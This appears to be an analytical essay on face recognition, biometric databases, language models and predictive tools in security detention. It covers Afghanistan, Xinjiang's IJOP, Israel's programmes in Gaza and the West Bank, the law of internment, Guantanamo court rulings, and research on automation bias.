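Face-recognition software finds the face in a picture, measures its features and converts the measurements into a string of numbers called a template. It then compares two templates and scores how similar they are. If the score is above a threshold that someone has set, the software reports a match. Fingerprint and iris scanners work the same way but are usually more accurate, because the person has to touch the device or look into it.

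*One-to-one verification* compares a traveller with the photograph on his identity card. *One-to-many search* compares him with every entry on a watchlist, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a traveller who is not on a watchlist of *N* entries has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N chance of at least one false match.

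| Comparisons for each traveller | Chance of a false match | False matches per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (his own card) | 0.0001% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | About 100 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | About 950 |

The error rate is invented, because neither Israel nor China has published one for the systems described below. The formula also optimistically treats every comparison as independent. Face-recognition software confuses people of the same sex, age and origin more often than people picked at random, so a watchlist of young men from one town will produce extra false alarms among the town's other young men. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST found that many programs made false matches 10 to 100 times more often in some demographic groups than in others.

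As in object detection, raising the threshold reduces false matches but means missing more wanted people. Emelie Andersin notes in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* that poor light, movement and awkward angles make false matches more likely, and that these conditions are common in Gaza.

In verification, the opposite error harms an honest traveller. The software may fail to match him with his own card because he has aged or grown a beard, and an officer may then suspect him of using someone else's papers.

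### American enrolment in Iraq and Afghanistan

The American military enrolled about two million people in a biometric database in Iraq. In Afghanistan, coalition forces collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from almost nine million, according to Jelena Pejic, a former Red Cross lawyer, in the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Detention*. The Afghan figure may be too high, since it would have been roughly a quarter of the population, and the New York Times put the number at 1.1 million in 2011.

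Soldiers enrolled people during patrols and at checkpoints, as well as applicants for jobs on bases, so having a record did not make someone a suspect. A separate watchlist identified people troops should question or detain. Pejic writes that commanders also used the database to link detainees to evidence of insurgent activity when deciding whom to hold or release.

Biometrics solved a problem in Afghanistan, where many people share a name and some give a false one. Troops can use a fingerprint to clear and release a man they detained because he shares a Taliban commander's name. They can also use one to catch someone who would otherwise go unnoticed. After nearly 500 prisoners tunnelled out of Kandahar's main prison in April 2011, Afghan and coalition forces recaptured about 35 within days through biometric checks, the New York Times reported. Police caught one in a routine traffic stop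 near his home.

The escaped prisoners were an easy case because nobody doubted that they belonged on the list. Other entries relied on an informant's word or an intelligence report, and a match did not show whether that information was true. Laboratories also compared enrolled fingerprints with prints found on bomb parts. Such a print is physical evidence that someone touched the part, but that person could be the shopkeeper who sold the battery.

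The records also remained after the government they were meant to protect had fallen. Pejic cites reports that after the Taliban took power in 2021, their fighters used captured biometric systems to find and detain, or execute, former members of the security forces. The Americans kept their master database in the United States, so the Taliban probably captured handheld devices and the Afghan government's records. The government's records would have been especially useful because they included people who had worked for the state.

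### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data on residents and alerts officials to people it flags. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examines the phone app that delivers these alerts. The organisation obtained a copy and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The researchers never logged in or saw the central system, so their findings show what tasks the app assigned to officials, but not how often officials carried them out.

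The platform draws on street cameras, some with face recognition, and on devices that record the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. At some checkpoints, "data doors" read these codes from people's phones as they walk through, without their knowledge. Petrol stations record number plates and make drivers swipe their identity cards. The platform also receives data on electricity use and parcel deliveries. During home visits, officials add other details by hand, including a person's height, blood type and religious status. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to make such visits.

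Much of the flagging seems to follow simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the platform prompts an officer to find out why. The app lists 36 types of person for special attention. A few have an obvious connection with violence, such as people who know how to make explosives and the relatives of people who blew themselves up. Others include people who seldom use their front door, have given up their smartphones, have too many children or collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm". The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks.

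When the app flagged unusual electricity use, an officer visited the household and chose a reason from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation work or "no explanation". He then recorded whether the police should investigate further, so he could in principle dismiss the flag. But the app also scored officials on their work, and the authorities detained officials they thought disloyal. An officer who cleared a suspect might have to answer for it later, so passing the case on would have been safer.

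Officers seem to have had less room for judgement at checkpoints. When the platform recognised someone there, the code allowed three instructions: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them at once. A man Human Rights Watch calls Alim had spent several weeks in a police detention centre and, by his account, was released because he was innocent. A week later, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station. They told him that the list changed every day and he should avoid public places.

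In another case, police did ask for an explanation when they found WhatsApp on the phone of a man who lived abroad and was visiting Xinjiang. He said phones in the country where he lived came with it installed, and they asked for a receipt. His wife sent one, but shortly afterwards the authorities took him to a "political education" camp. Human Rights Watch changed the names of the people it interviewed, and outsiders cannot check their accounts, though the app's list of suspicious software does include WhatsApp.

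### One week in June 2017

Xinjiang's Autonomous Regional Party Committee, the regional Communist Party leadership, counted 24,412 "suspicious persons" flagged by the platform in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017, about one in every 400 residents. Its *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives this figure and records what happened to the people flagged. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists released the leaked bulletin in 2019 as part of the "China Cables".

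| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Temporarily impossible to detain | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The figures contain small errors. For instance, the four prefectures' totals add up to 200 more than the overall total, which may be a copying or translation mistake. The overall pattern is still clear. Of those flagged, excluding the people officials could not yet detain and the 419 with no recorded outcome, 89% lost their liberty. The committee gave no figure for people checked and cleared, but even if all 419 were cleared, they would make up less than 2% of those flagged.

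Local officials had some discretion. Hotan prefecture criminally detained 542 of its 3,282 flagged people, while Kashgar, with 16,354, reported no criminal detentions and sent 11,165 people to education and training. The two prefectures may have had different kinds of suspects, but a gap that large suggests that their officials chose differently between forms of custody. There is much less evidence that they chose whether to detain people at all.

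The committee told officials to "enter households, visit, inquire, and investigate thoroughly", so it did not intend the flag to settle the matter alone. They were also to choose the measure according to the "weights" of a person's tags, and to use more severe measures when many members of a group had tags. They were then to combine data on a suspect's behaviour and relationships into a "chain of evidence" for prosecutors and courts. A flag could therefore help decide the detention and then become part of the case for it.

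Many of the flags were hard to act on because the underlying records were wrong. Some people had moved away or died, and others used phones or identity papers registered to someone else. The committee called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them, rather than treating the errors as a sign that the database was unreliable. Public officials could clear the matter up with their employer and sign a guarantee if the check found no problem, but the bulletin mentions no such procedure for people such as farmers or shopkeepers.

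### The Chinese government's account

The Chinese government describes these measures as a response to terrorism. Xinjiang has suffered serious attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in its capital, Urumqi, that killed dozens of people. The government blames separatists and religious extremists, some with foreign support. In a white paper of March 2019, it said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. It calls the camps vocational training centres and says they prevent extremism and have stopped the attacks. When the cables appeared, the Chinese embassy in London dismissed them as "pure fabrication and fake news".

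Human Rights Watch accepts that violent attacks took place but argues that countering terrorism was not a central goal of the platform. Only one page of the app appeared to use the word "terrorism", though this is not conclusive because the central system might contain more than the app does. The government's own numbers are stronger evidence. In one week, four prefectures took 16,389 flagged people into custody, more than all the terrorists the government said it had arrested in about five years. Even if police had made all of those terrorism arrests in that week, about 3,400 of the people taken into custody, or a fifth, would not have been terrorists by the government's count.

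Beijing would reply that the training is preventive and meant for people who have not yet committed serious crimes. That could explain the high numbers, but not how the authorities can identify a future attacker from an unused front door or a messaging app. The absence of attacks is also weak evidence, since detaining such a large share of a population might reduce violence even if the authorities had picked people at random.

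### Face recognition in the West Bank and Gaza

Israeli soldiers in the West Bank photographed tens of thousands of Palestinians, including children, for a face-recognition database, according to WNYC Studios' *Israeli Military Surveillance Program Targets And Monitors Palestinians Using Facial Recognition Technology*, an interview about a 2021 Washington Post investigation. Former soldiers told the Post that units competed to take the most pictures, and that the phone app, Blue Wolf, showed a colour indicating whether to arrest a person, detain them or leave them alone. In 2023 Amnesty International described a related system at checkpoints in Hebron that automatically enrolled faces it did not recognise. The Israeli military told the Post that it carried out routine security operations as part of the fight against terrorism and could not comment on its capabilities.

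A soldier can read a colour quickly at a busy checkpoint, but the same colour can mean that a man is wanted for a shooting or that another unit only wants to question him. The soldier would have to look up the record to find out which, and the public accounts do not establish how often soldiers did so.

The Israeli military introduced face recognition in Gaza during the war that began in October 2023. That November, the United Nations humanitarian office reported that displaced Palestinians moving south had to show identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a facial scan. Three Israeli intelligence officials confirmed the programme to the New York Times in March 2024, according to Ynetnews. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* reports that the military used software from the Israeli company Corsight to pick faces out of crowds and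 drone footage. Intelligence staff also uploaded pictures of known people to Google Photos and used its ordinary search function to look for them.

Corsight advertises that its software can recognise a person from less than half of their face. An Israeli officer told the New York Times that the programme had wrongly flagged civilians as wanted members of Hamas. Firstpost, summarising the Times, reports that soldiers detained many such people without questioning the system's reliability, though nobody has published a count.

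In the best-known case, soldiers at a checkpoint picked out Mosab Abu Toha, a Palestinian poet, as he was leaving northern Gaza with his family in November 2023. He says they blindfolded, beat and interrogated him over two days before letting him go and calling his detention a "mistake". The military said at the time that it had questioned him and others because of intelligence about contacts between civilians and armed groups.

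Face recognition software probably identified Abu Toha correctly, although many accounts present his arrest as a failure of the technology. He wondered how the soldiers "could suddenly know my full legal name", which suggests a correct match. According to the New York Times, his name was on an Israeli list of wanted people. If so, the error was in the list, and perfectly accurate face recognition would have led to the same arrest.

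A military spokesman declined to discuss the programme with the Times. He said the military carried out necessary security and intelligence operations while making significant efforts to minimise harm to uninvolved people.

### Intercepted messages and lists of suspects

Israel's signals intelligence Unit 8200 has also been training a large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, on intercepted Palestinian conversations, the Guardian, Local Call and +972 Magazine reported in March 2025. According to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, three security sources confirmed the model existed, and one said it had been trained on about 100 billion words of Arabic. Commercial models handled formal written Arabic well enough but not the spoken dialects, so ordinary calls with no intelligence value were useful training material.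 The Jerusalem Post adds that the developers also trained the model to recognise armed groups' military terms.

The model was meant to let an officer ask questions about a particular person, such as whether he had ever met a certain suspect. Ori Goshen, the co-chief executive of an Israeli company whose staff worked on the project as reservists, said such models could also produce lists of suspects, but warned that their answers often make no sense. A fluent false answer may be harder to catch than a false face match because the officer has no photograph to compare it with. To check the answer, the officer would have to go back to the original recording, which is the work the model is supposed to save.

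The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists could not establish whether the military had begun to use it. The military was already using smaller language models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and search them for key words. Sources said that the military used the models to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack Israelis, and to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. Commanders who knew no Arabic could read the translations and choose people to arrest. One source said that the military sometimes arrested people only because a division commander wanted 100 arrests a month.

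An arrest made this way can lead to administrative detention, in which the military holds a person for six months at a time without charge, on evidence it does not disclose. Several sources said a vague suspicion was often enough. Anger is common under military occupation, so an angry message is weak evidence that its sender is planning an attack.

These sources are anonymous, and their claim that the software greatly increased arrests is hard to test. The number of Palestinians in administrative detention rose from about 1,300 just before the war to about 3,300 in January 2024, well before the large model was ready, according to prison service figures obtained by the Israeli rights group HaMoked. The army had also greatly expanded its raids after the Hamas attack, so the smaller models may have made mass arrests easier to carry out without causing the policy. The military's spokesperson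 did not answer detailed questions but told +972 Magazine that the military used such tools in "a rigorous process led by professionals".

An older case shows the risk of acting on a machine translation without reading the original. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post showing him next to a bulldozer. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook automatically translated into Hebrew as "attack them". According to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. An Arabic speaker corrected the mistake in a few seconds, but only after the man was in custody. Police released him after several hours.

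### Whether anyone assessed the person

There are no publicly confirmed cases of an algorithm alone deciding to detain someone, according to Pejic's article for the Lieber Institute. In all the systems described here, a person made the arrest and another could have ended the detention. Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the International Committee of the Red Cross, set a higher standard. They think a human must make a legal determination about each individual. The table applies this standard to the public evidence.

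| System | Who acted on the flag | Did that person assess the individual? |
|---|---|---|
| American biometrics | Patrol, then a commander | The patrol mostly followed the watchlist; the commander could weigh other evidence |
| IJOP home visits | Police or local officials | Yes, but with strong pressure to confirm the flag |
| IJOP checkpoints | Police at the checkpoint | Seldom, in the accounts available |
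| Face recognition in Gaza | Soldiers, then interrogators | Apparently only after the arrest |
| West Bank arrest lists | Area commanders | Unclear; an arrest quota would leave little room for it |

Xinjiang suggests that human involvement alone is not enough. Officials there visited homes, asked questions and wrote reports, and probably spent far more time on each person than a soldier at a Gaza checkpoint could. Yet almost nobody in the June 2017 figures can have been cleared. Abu Toha's interrogators, by contrast, released him, but only after he had spent two days in custody and, by his account, been beaten.

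How many flagged people officials release, and how soon, is a useful sign of whether they really assess the flags. If a watchlist produces false alarms and officials release almost nobody, they are probably acting on the flags without checking them. A high release rate would show that someone was checking, but also that the flags were poor. Israel has not published these figures for its checkpoints.

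States could also test the software's flags before anyone acts on them. Hackett and Comninos suggest "shadow" tests, in which software runs on real cases but its output is kept from the people making the decisions. Experts then compare the output with those decisions. But it is hard to know which decisions were right. Bridgeman, a lawyer who has written on predictive tools in detention, points out that developers would need reliable information on whether the people detained earlier had been a threat. Detention records show only whom the authorities held, so software trained on them would repeat any mistakes the authorities made.

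## What the law requires before and during detention

An alert at a checkpoint may justify stopping and questioning a man. To hold him for months without a criminal charge, a state needs a legal ground and must keep checking that it still applies. Holding someone this way is called security detention, or internment. Its purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish a crime, so officials usually have to predict what the person would do if released. Lawyers have debated since at least 2018 whether software should help officials make these predictions.

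### The legal grounds

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 has the most detailed rules, but they cover civilians in wars between states. Article 42 allows a state to intern foreign civilians on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". Article 78 allows an occupying power to intern residents for "imperative reasons of security". Under Article 43, a court or administrative board must reconsider an Article 42 internment as soon as possible and then at least twice a year. Internees in occupied territory have a right of appeal and, if possible, a review every six months. The Third Convention lets a state hold captured enemy soldiers until active hostilities end simply because they belong to the enemy's army, so they have no such reviews.

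In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Mačák reads Articles 42 and 78 as allowing a state to intern a class of civilians without assessing each one. Pejic thinks that each person must be assessed individually, as do Hackett and Comninos of the Red Cross. Their reading is more convincing, since it is hard to show that detaining a whole category of people is absolutely necessary. In the *Čelebići* case (1998), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a civilian's nationality or alignment with the enemy was not by itself a valid reason to intern him.

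The rules are much less detailed for conflicts between a state and an armed group, which include most counter-terrorism wars. Common Article 3 of the four Geneva Conventions and the second Additional Protocol of 1977 require humane treatment of detainees, but neither specifies whom a state may detain for security reasons or how often each case must be reviewed.

Article 9 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights fills part of this gap by banning arbitrary detention and giving detainees the right to go to court. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, does not let states suspend the ban even in an emergency, according to *Algorithmic Detention and International Human Rights Law* (2021). Teferra (2016) points out in *National security and the right to liberty in armed conflict* that the committee accepts national security as a possible ground for detention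 but considers the risk of arbitrariness severe. The committee's 2014 guidance requires the state to prove that the person is a present, direct and imperative threat that lesser measures cannot deal with, and the state has to prove more the longer the detention lasts. In armed conflict, however, the committee treats detention that humanitarian law authorises and regulates as in principle not arbitrary. A state fighting an armed group therefore needs to know whether humanitarian law authorises detention.

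### Whether a power to detain exists

British troops captured Serdar Mohammed in Helmand, Afghanistan, on 7 April 2010. The government says the troops saw him run from a ten-hour firefight and drop a grenade launcher, and that intelligence identified him as a senior Taliban commander. He said he was a farmer. The multinational force's policy was to release detainees or hand them to the Afghan authorities within 96 hours. A British minister approved holding Mohammed longer "to gain valuable intelligence", and he then waited in British custody for a place in an Afghan prison. Britain held him for 110 days in all, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Al-Waheed and Ministry of Defence*.

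In May 2014 the High Court in London ruled that neither humanitarian law nor the UN resolutions on Afghanistan allowed Britain to hold a detainee beyond 96 hours. Supporters of an implied power to detain argue that the drafters of the humanitarian law treaties must have expected internment, because the treaties regulate the treatment of people "interned or detained". Teferra thinks security detention is lawful in such conflicts but rejects this argument, because humanitarian law also regulates war without authorising anyone to start one.

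Mačák objects to inferring a power to detain fighters from a power to kill them, because the treaties contain no express power to kill in these conflicts either, and because some people who threaten security are not lawful targets. He still favours an implied power to detain, partly because forces in some conflicts would otherwise have no legal basis for holding anyone. This gap could equally be a reason for governments to pass a law that sets out grounds and procedures for detention.

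In *Al-Waheed v Ministry of Defence* (2017), the UK Supreme Court decided Mohammed's case together with that of an Iraqi detainee. It held, by seven votes to two, that Security Council resolutions allowed British forces to detain people for more than 96 hours for imperative reasons of security. According to the court's summary, the majority found it unnecessary to decide whether customary law contains such a power. Lord Reed, who dissented, concluded that it does not, and Lord Sumption, who wrote the lead judgment, was inclined to agree. The ruling therefore does little to help a state that detains militants abroad without a UN resolution. The United States relies on its own legislation. Its Supreme Court held in 2004 that Congress's authorisation of force after the September 2001 attacks included a power to detain Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters for the duration of the conflict.

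Lord Sumption also wrote that states may not detain someone solely to obtain intelligence. This matters for people whom software identifies through their contacts, because someone who often calls militants may know a lot about them without being dangerous.

### What officials must decide about the person

To detain a civilian, officials must decide whether the person poses a serious threat and whether detention is necessary to prevent it, and at each review they must decide whether it is still necessary. A score built from group patterns is relevant mainly to whether the person poses a threat, and it isn't enough to decide that. If 80% of earlier detainees with a certain combination of age, contacts and travel turned out to be dangerous, a new detainee with the same combination could still be among the other 20%, and only evidence about him can show whether he is.

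The score also doesn't indicate whether a lesser measure would be enough, such as ordering him to live in a particular town or report to the police. Article 132 of the Fourth Convention requires release as soon as the reasons for internment no longer exist. But if the software uses last year's phone records, he will get the same score at every review, even if the group he supposedly belonged to has disbanded.

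Human reviewers can make this mistake without any software. At each review of Mohammed's case, the legal adviser asked whether he "has done something" that made him a threat. His past actions could not change, so an officer could easily have copied the answer from one review to the next. Late reviews are also a problem. Amnesty International reported in 2024 that a wartime amendment let Israel hold detainees from Gaza for up to 75 days before bringing them before a judge.

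American courts handling Guantanamo cases ask whether the detainee was part of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or an associated force, or substantially supported one, not whether he would be dangerous if released. Software that scores people's resemblance to known members comes closer to answering the courts' question, though a person can resemble members without being one. Boards at Guantanamo do periodically assess how dangerous the detainees are, but the United States treats these reviews as discretionary, Bridgeman notes.

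### The debate over predictive tools

American judges already use risk-assessment software when they decide on bail, sentences and parole. In *Detaining by algorithm*, a post that followed her longer article *Predicting Enemies*, Deeks (2019) expected armed forces to build similar tools for detention. Such tools could make decisions more consistent, since two officers may treat the same file differently. They could also recommend release, and Deeks raises the possibility of a rule that the military frees anyone with a low risk score unless an official makes a compelling case against release.

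A tool might be better suited to decisions about release than about detention, as an invented example shows. Suppose a camp holds 1,000 people, of whom 200 would be a serious threat if released. The tool gives a high score to 80% of those 200 and, wrongly, to 20% of the other 800. Half of the 320 high scores are therefore wrong, while 640 of the 680 low scores (94%) are right. The tool would be quite useful for choosing whose release to consider first, although 40 of the low scorers would be dangerous. A high score would be far too weak a reason to keep anyone in the camp.

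Several people told Deeks that using such tools is unfair because it means judging a detainee by what others have done. One, a judge, said he considered only the person in front of him. Deeks accepts that the objection has some force but thinks it should not stop all development. She argues that the military might still want to use the software if tests show that it predicts better than people do. Officers would make the final decision and could consider factors the software leaves out, such as remorse. Judges also use "algorithms" when they rely on their memories of similar defendants.

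Deeks's last point is fair, but a detainee can try to persuade a judge that he differs from the others, whereas a program uses only the features its developers chose. Her point about officers depends on whether they actually overrule the software, and she warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence.

The lack of good data is a more serious problem. Deeks warns of a "portability trap", in which developers move a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. Civilian tools rely heavily on past convictions, which prosecutors had to prove, and on arrests, which require probable cause. Pejic points out in her Lieber Institute article that detainees in a war usually have no police or court record that the detaining army can consult. The software would have to use intelligence reports and patterns of behaviour, which nobody has tested as thoroughly.

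Bridgeman doubts that anyone could build a usable model during a war. A model is reliable only for people who resemble those in its training data, and in a war alliances and habits can change within weeks. An army would also find it hard to measure the model's mistakes. The army may learn that it was wrong to release a man if he later attacks, but a harmless man who stays in detention has no chance to prove that he is harmless. Bridgeman asks whether a model would be more accurate, cheaper or faster than existing reviews, and nobody has published a comparison that would answer her question.

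Lorna McGregor, writing in 2019 in the same International Committee of the Red Cross blog series as Deeks and Bridgeman, observes that predictive algorithms increasingly face challenges under human rights law in civilian life too. In 2025 Hackett and Comninos added a legal version of the portability trap. A tool designed for high-security prisons, for example, may be unlawful in a prisoner-of-war camp, where inmates are entitled to move freely inside the perimeter. They also argue that software is not inherently impartial, because it can repeat and amplify biases in its training data.

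None of these writers wants software to make the final decision. Pejic thinks that a model should recommend detention only with very high confidence, and that armies must first decide which error rates they can accept. On present evidence, the most defensible use of such a model would be to pick out cases for early review, with a person deciding each one. The risk is that officials come to treat the absence of a low score as a reason to keep someone detained.

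### How American courts test intelligence

No published judgment has examined a detention based on such a score. The Guantanamo cases, which reached the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), show how courts treat intelligence when they cannot question its source.

Huzaifa Parhat was a Uighur who had fled China and was living in a camp in Afghanistan when American aircraft destroyed it in October 2001. Nobody claimed he had fought the United States. A military tribunal nevertheless found him to be an enemy combatant, because one of the camp's leaders allegedly led a Uighur independence group with ties to al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The main evidence for those ties was four American intelligence documents, which described events as having "reportedly" happened but almost never identified who had reported them.

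The government argued that the claims were reliable because at least three of the documents contained them. Courthouse News reported that the judges compared this argument to a Lewis Carroll character's insistence that whatever he says three times is true. Parhat offered substantial evidence that several of the claims came from the Chinese government, which he had fled. If he was right, the documents were repeating a single hostile source. The tribunal also had not seen testimony suggesting that the camp was older than Taliban rule.

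In *Parhat v. Gates* (2008), the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected the tribunal's finding. The rules allowed the tribunal to presume that government evidence was accurate unless the detainee rebutted it. The judges reasoned that nobody can rebut evidence in practice if the tribunal can't assess how reliable it is, so both the tribunal and the court had to be able to assess it.

Three years later the same court was more generous to the government. Adnan Latif, a Yemeni, said he had travelled to the region for medical treatment. The case against him depended on a single intelligence report, according to Lawfare. The trial judge found the report unreliable and ordered his release. The D.C. Circuit (2011) voted two to one to set that order aside, partly because the judge had not given an official record a "presumption of regularity".

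Judge Janice Rogers Brown tried to keep the presumption narrow. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, she distinguished the source of a statement from the official who writes it down. The court would presume that the official had correctly identified the source and summarised the statement, but not that the statement was true. *The Emerging Law of Detention 2.0* (Brookings, 2016) draws the same distinction.

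Judge David Tatel dissented. He thought such a presumption suits routine paperwork but not a report produced by a secret method in wartime. He feared the ruling came "perilously close" to treating whatever the government says as true, according to SCOTUSblog's *Major win for U.S. on detainees*. The court had used the same words against the government in Parhat's case. The judges also disagreed over an earlier case, *Barhoumi*, which depended on an English translation of a captured fighter's Arabic diary. Tatel, who wrote that decision, said the court had not presumed the translation correct, as Yin (2011) explains.

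Brown wrote that detainees could also benefit from the presumption. But emptywheel's *Latif* complains that she did not apply it to an American record that listed medical papers among Latif's possessions when he was captured. Censors blacked out about a quarter of her opinion, so outsiders cannot judge how good the disputed report was.

A court applying *Parhat* to a machine-made report would want to trace each item to its origin. A phone record, a watchlist entry based on that record and a score calculated from both would count as one piece of evidence. Judges would give very little weight to a score whose inputs they could not examine.

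Under *Latif*, a court might presume that an analyst had copied the phone number and the score correctly, but it would still have to decide whether the score was right. That presumption is reasonable for an automatic log, since a receiver that stores a time and a handset number probably makes fewer copying errors than a tired interpreter. It would be dangerous for machine translation or summaries, because the recording itself is the doubtful step. A court that presumed the software had translated correctly would have accepted "attack them" as the translation of the Palestinian builder's "good morning".

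*Parhat* is the better guide for such evidence, but *Latif* carries more legal weight. *Latif* concerned habeas corpus, the ordinary way to challenge a detention in court, whereas Parhat used a special review procedure that ended in 2009.

### A man held on a phone link and a face match

Suppose soldiers detain a man because his phone called a bomb-maker's phone six times and a checkpoint camera matched his face to a watchlist. The board reviewing his case should first find out why he was on the list. If analysts had added him because of the calls, a correct face match would show only that the soldiers had caught the man they were looking for. It would add nothing to the evidence that he was dangerous, however high its similarity score.

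The table lists what the board needs to see, what it should tell Samir, and what the army might want to keep secret.

| | Phone link | Face match |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The call records, and evidence that he was using the phone in March | Both photographs, and the reason for the watchlist entry |
| Match score | How unusual such calls are among ordinary people | The similarity score and the threshold |
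| Error rate | How often such links lead to the wrong user | False matches among men of his age and origin, with pictures of this quality |
| Contrary evidence | Innocent reasons for the calls; proof that he sold the phone | Other people who scored almost as high; fingerprints that do not match |
| What to tell him | The number, the dates and whom he allegedly called | Where the camera matched him, and what the list accuses him of |
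| What the army may withhold | How it obtained the records | The informant's name |

If the board tells Samir only that he has "links to terrorists", he cannot answer the allegation. If it gives him the phone number and the month, he may be able to show that he sold the phone in February, or that the bomb-maker also repaired generators and was fixing Samir's.

The UK Supreme Court set similar minimum conditions in Mohammed's case. The authorities must tell a detainee the gist of the facts against him, as far as they can without compromising secrets, and explain the review procedure. They must let him contact people outside who can help him obtain evidence, and let him put his side of the case. Mohammed had none of this after his first day, and probably did not know the reviews were taking place. The officer who authorised his detention also reviewed it, advised mostly by his subordinates.

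Mohammed might have had questions about the grenade launcher. The legal adviser wrote that it lay hidden along the route Mohammed had run, but the review committee thought a prosecution would be weak, partly because nobody had recovered it. Both statements could be true if the troops saw the weapon and left it there. The committee also thought the biometric evidence linking him to other weapons was poor.

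Secrecy may leave a detainee with even less information when software is involved. Hackett and Comninos describe a "double black-box effect", in which officers cannot fully understand why the software recommended detention and the detainee cannot see what the officers have withheld. In 2009, the European Court of Human Rights limited the use of secret evidence in a case about foreign terrorism suspects held in Britain. Security-cleared lawyers could see the secret evidence but could not discuss it with the suspects. The court held that a hearing was unfair if the suspect knew only general accusations and the secret evidence was decisive.

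Under that standard, an army that could not tell Samir the number or the month would have to rely on other evidence or release him. It would have less excuse for hiding the software's error rate, because revealing that would not expose an informant, though the army might fear that militants would learn how to avoid detection.

### Release and redress

Winning in court does not always lead to release. The judges in Parhat's case told the government to free him, transfer him or hold a new hearing. The government later stopped claiming that he was an enemy combatant, but it would neither send him back to China nor admit him to the United States. He went to Bermuda in June 2009, a year after the ruling. Latif died at Guantanamo in September 2012, three months after the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

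Article 9 of the Covenant gives anyone unlawfully detained an enforceable right to compensation, but Mohammed may get little. An Afghan court convicted him of insurgency offences, and he remained in prison until June 2014. The UK Supreme Court held that Britain owed him compensation to the extent that the weeks of questioning had lengthened his overall imprisonment. It left open whether his detention was unlawful on other grounds. An unfair review did not automatically entitle him to damages, because a fair one might also have kept him in custody.

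Abd Ali Hameed Al-Waheed, the Iraqi whose case the court heard with Mohammed's, did receive damages. British troops had arrested him in 2007 at his wife's home in Basra, where they said they had found bomb components. They released him after six and a half weeks because they had no evidence that he had handled the explosives. In December 2017 the High Court awarded him £33,300, of which only £3,300 was for unlawful detention, at £100 a day for 33 days. The rest was for ill-treatment.

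Compensation does not correct the data that led to an arrest. In Xinjiang, the man Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm at a shopping mall a week after the police had released him. To prevent such alarms, the reviewing body would have to send its decision and reasons to the watchlist's operator, who would then have to correct his entry and recalculate any scores based on it, including those of people the software had flagged because they knew him.

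## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

In spring 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth assured the Senate Armed Services Committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", Lyngaas reports. That assurance means little if the people making the decisions approve whatever the software proposes. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Researchers have tested how well people catch a machine's mistakes, but seldom with soldiers.

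### Commission, omission and aversion

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, leads to two kinds of mistake. Reviewers make an *error of commission* when they act on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a trader whom the software has misidentified as a courier. They make an *error of omission* when they fail to act because the software gave no alert. For example, a drone crew might stop looking for children because the software has not marked any on the screen.

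The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. An officer with this fault might ignore a correct warning that a building is a school, or keep a man in custody after a fingerprint check has cleared him.

Accidents with air-defence systems illustrate both tendencies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) write in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that faults in the Patriot's automatic tracking and its recognition of friendly aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003. They partly blame a habit of relying on the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board, as an example of aversion. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and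 the crew rejected this. The Navy's inquiry described something closer to misreading the system than distrusting it. The system had recorded a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian code, but crewmen under stress reported that it was descending and took it for a fighter.

### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI program, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether its advice was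 right.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was a program, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for people with some knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn see this pattern as beginners' overconfidence, which fades as people learn more. The estimate for the most knowledgeable is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

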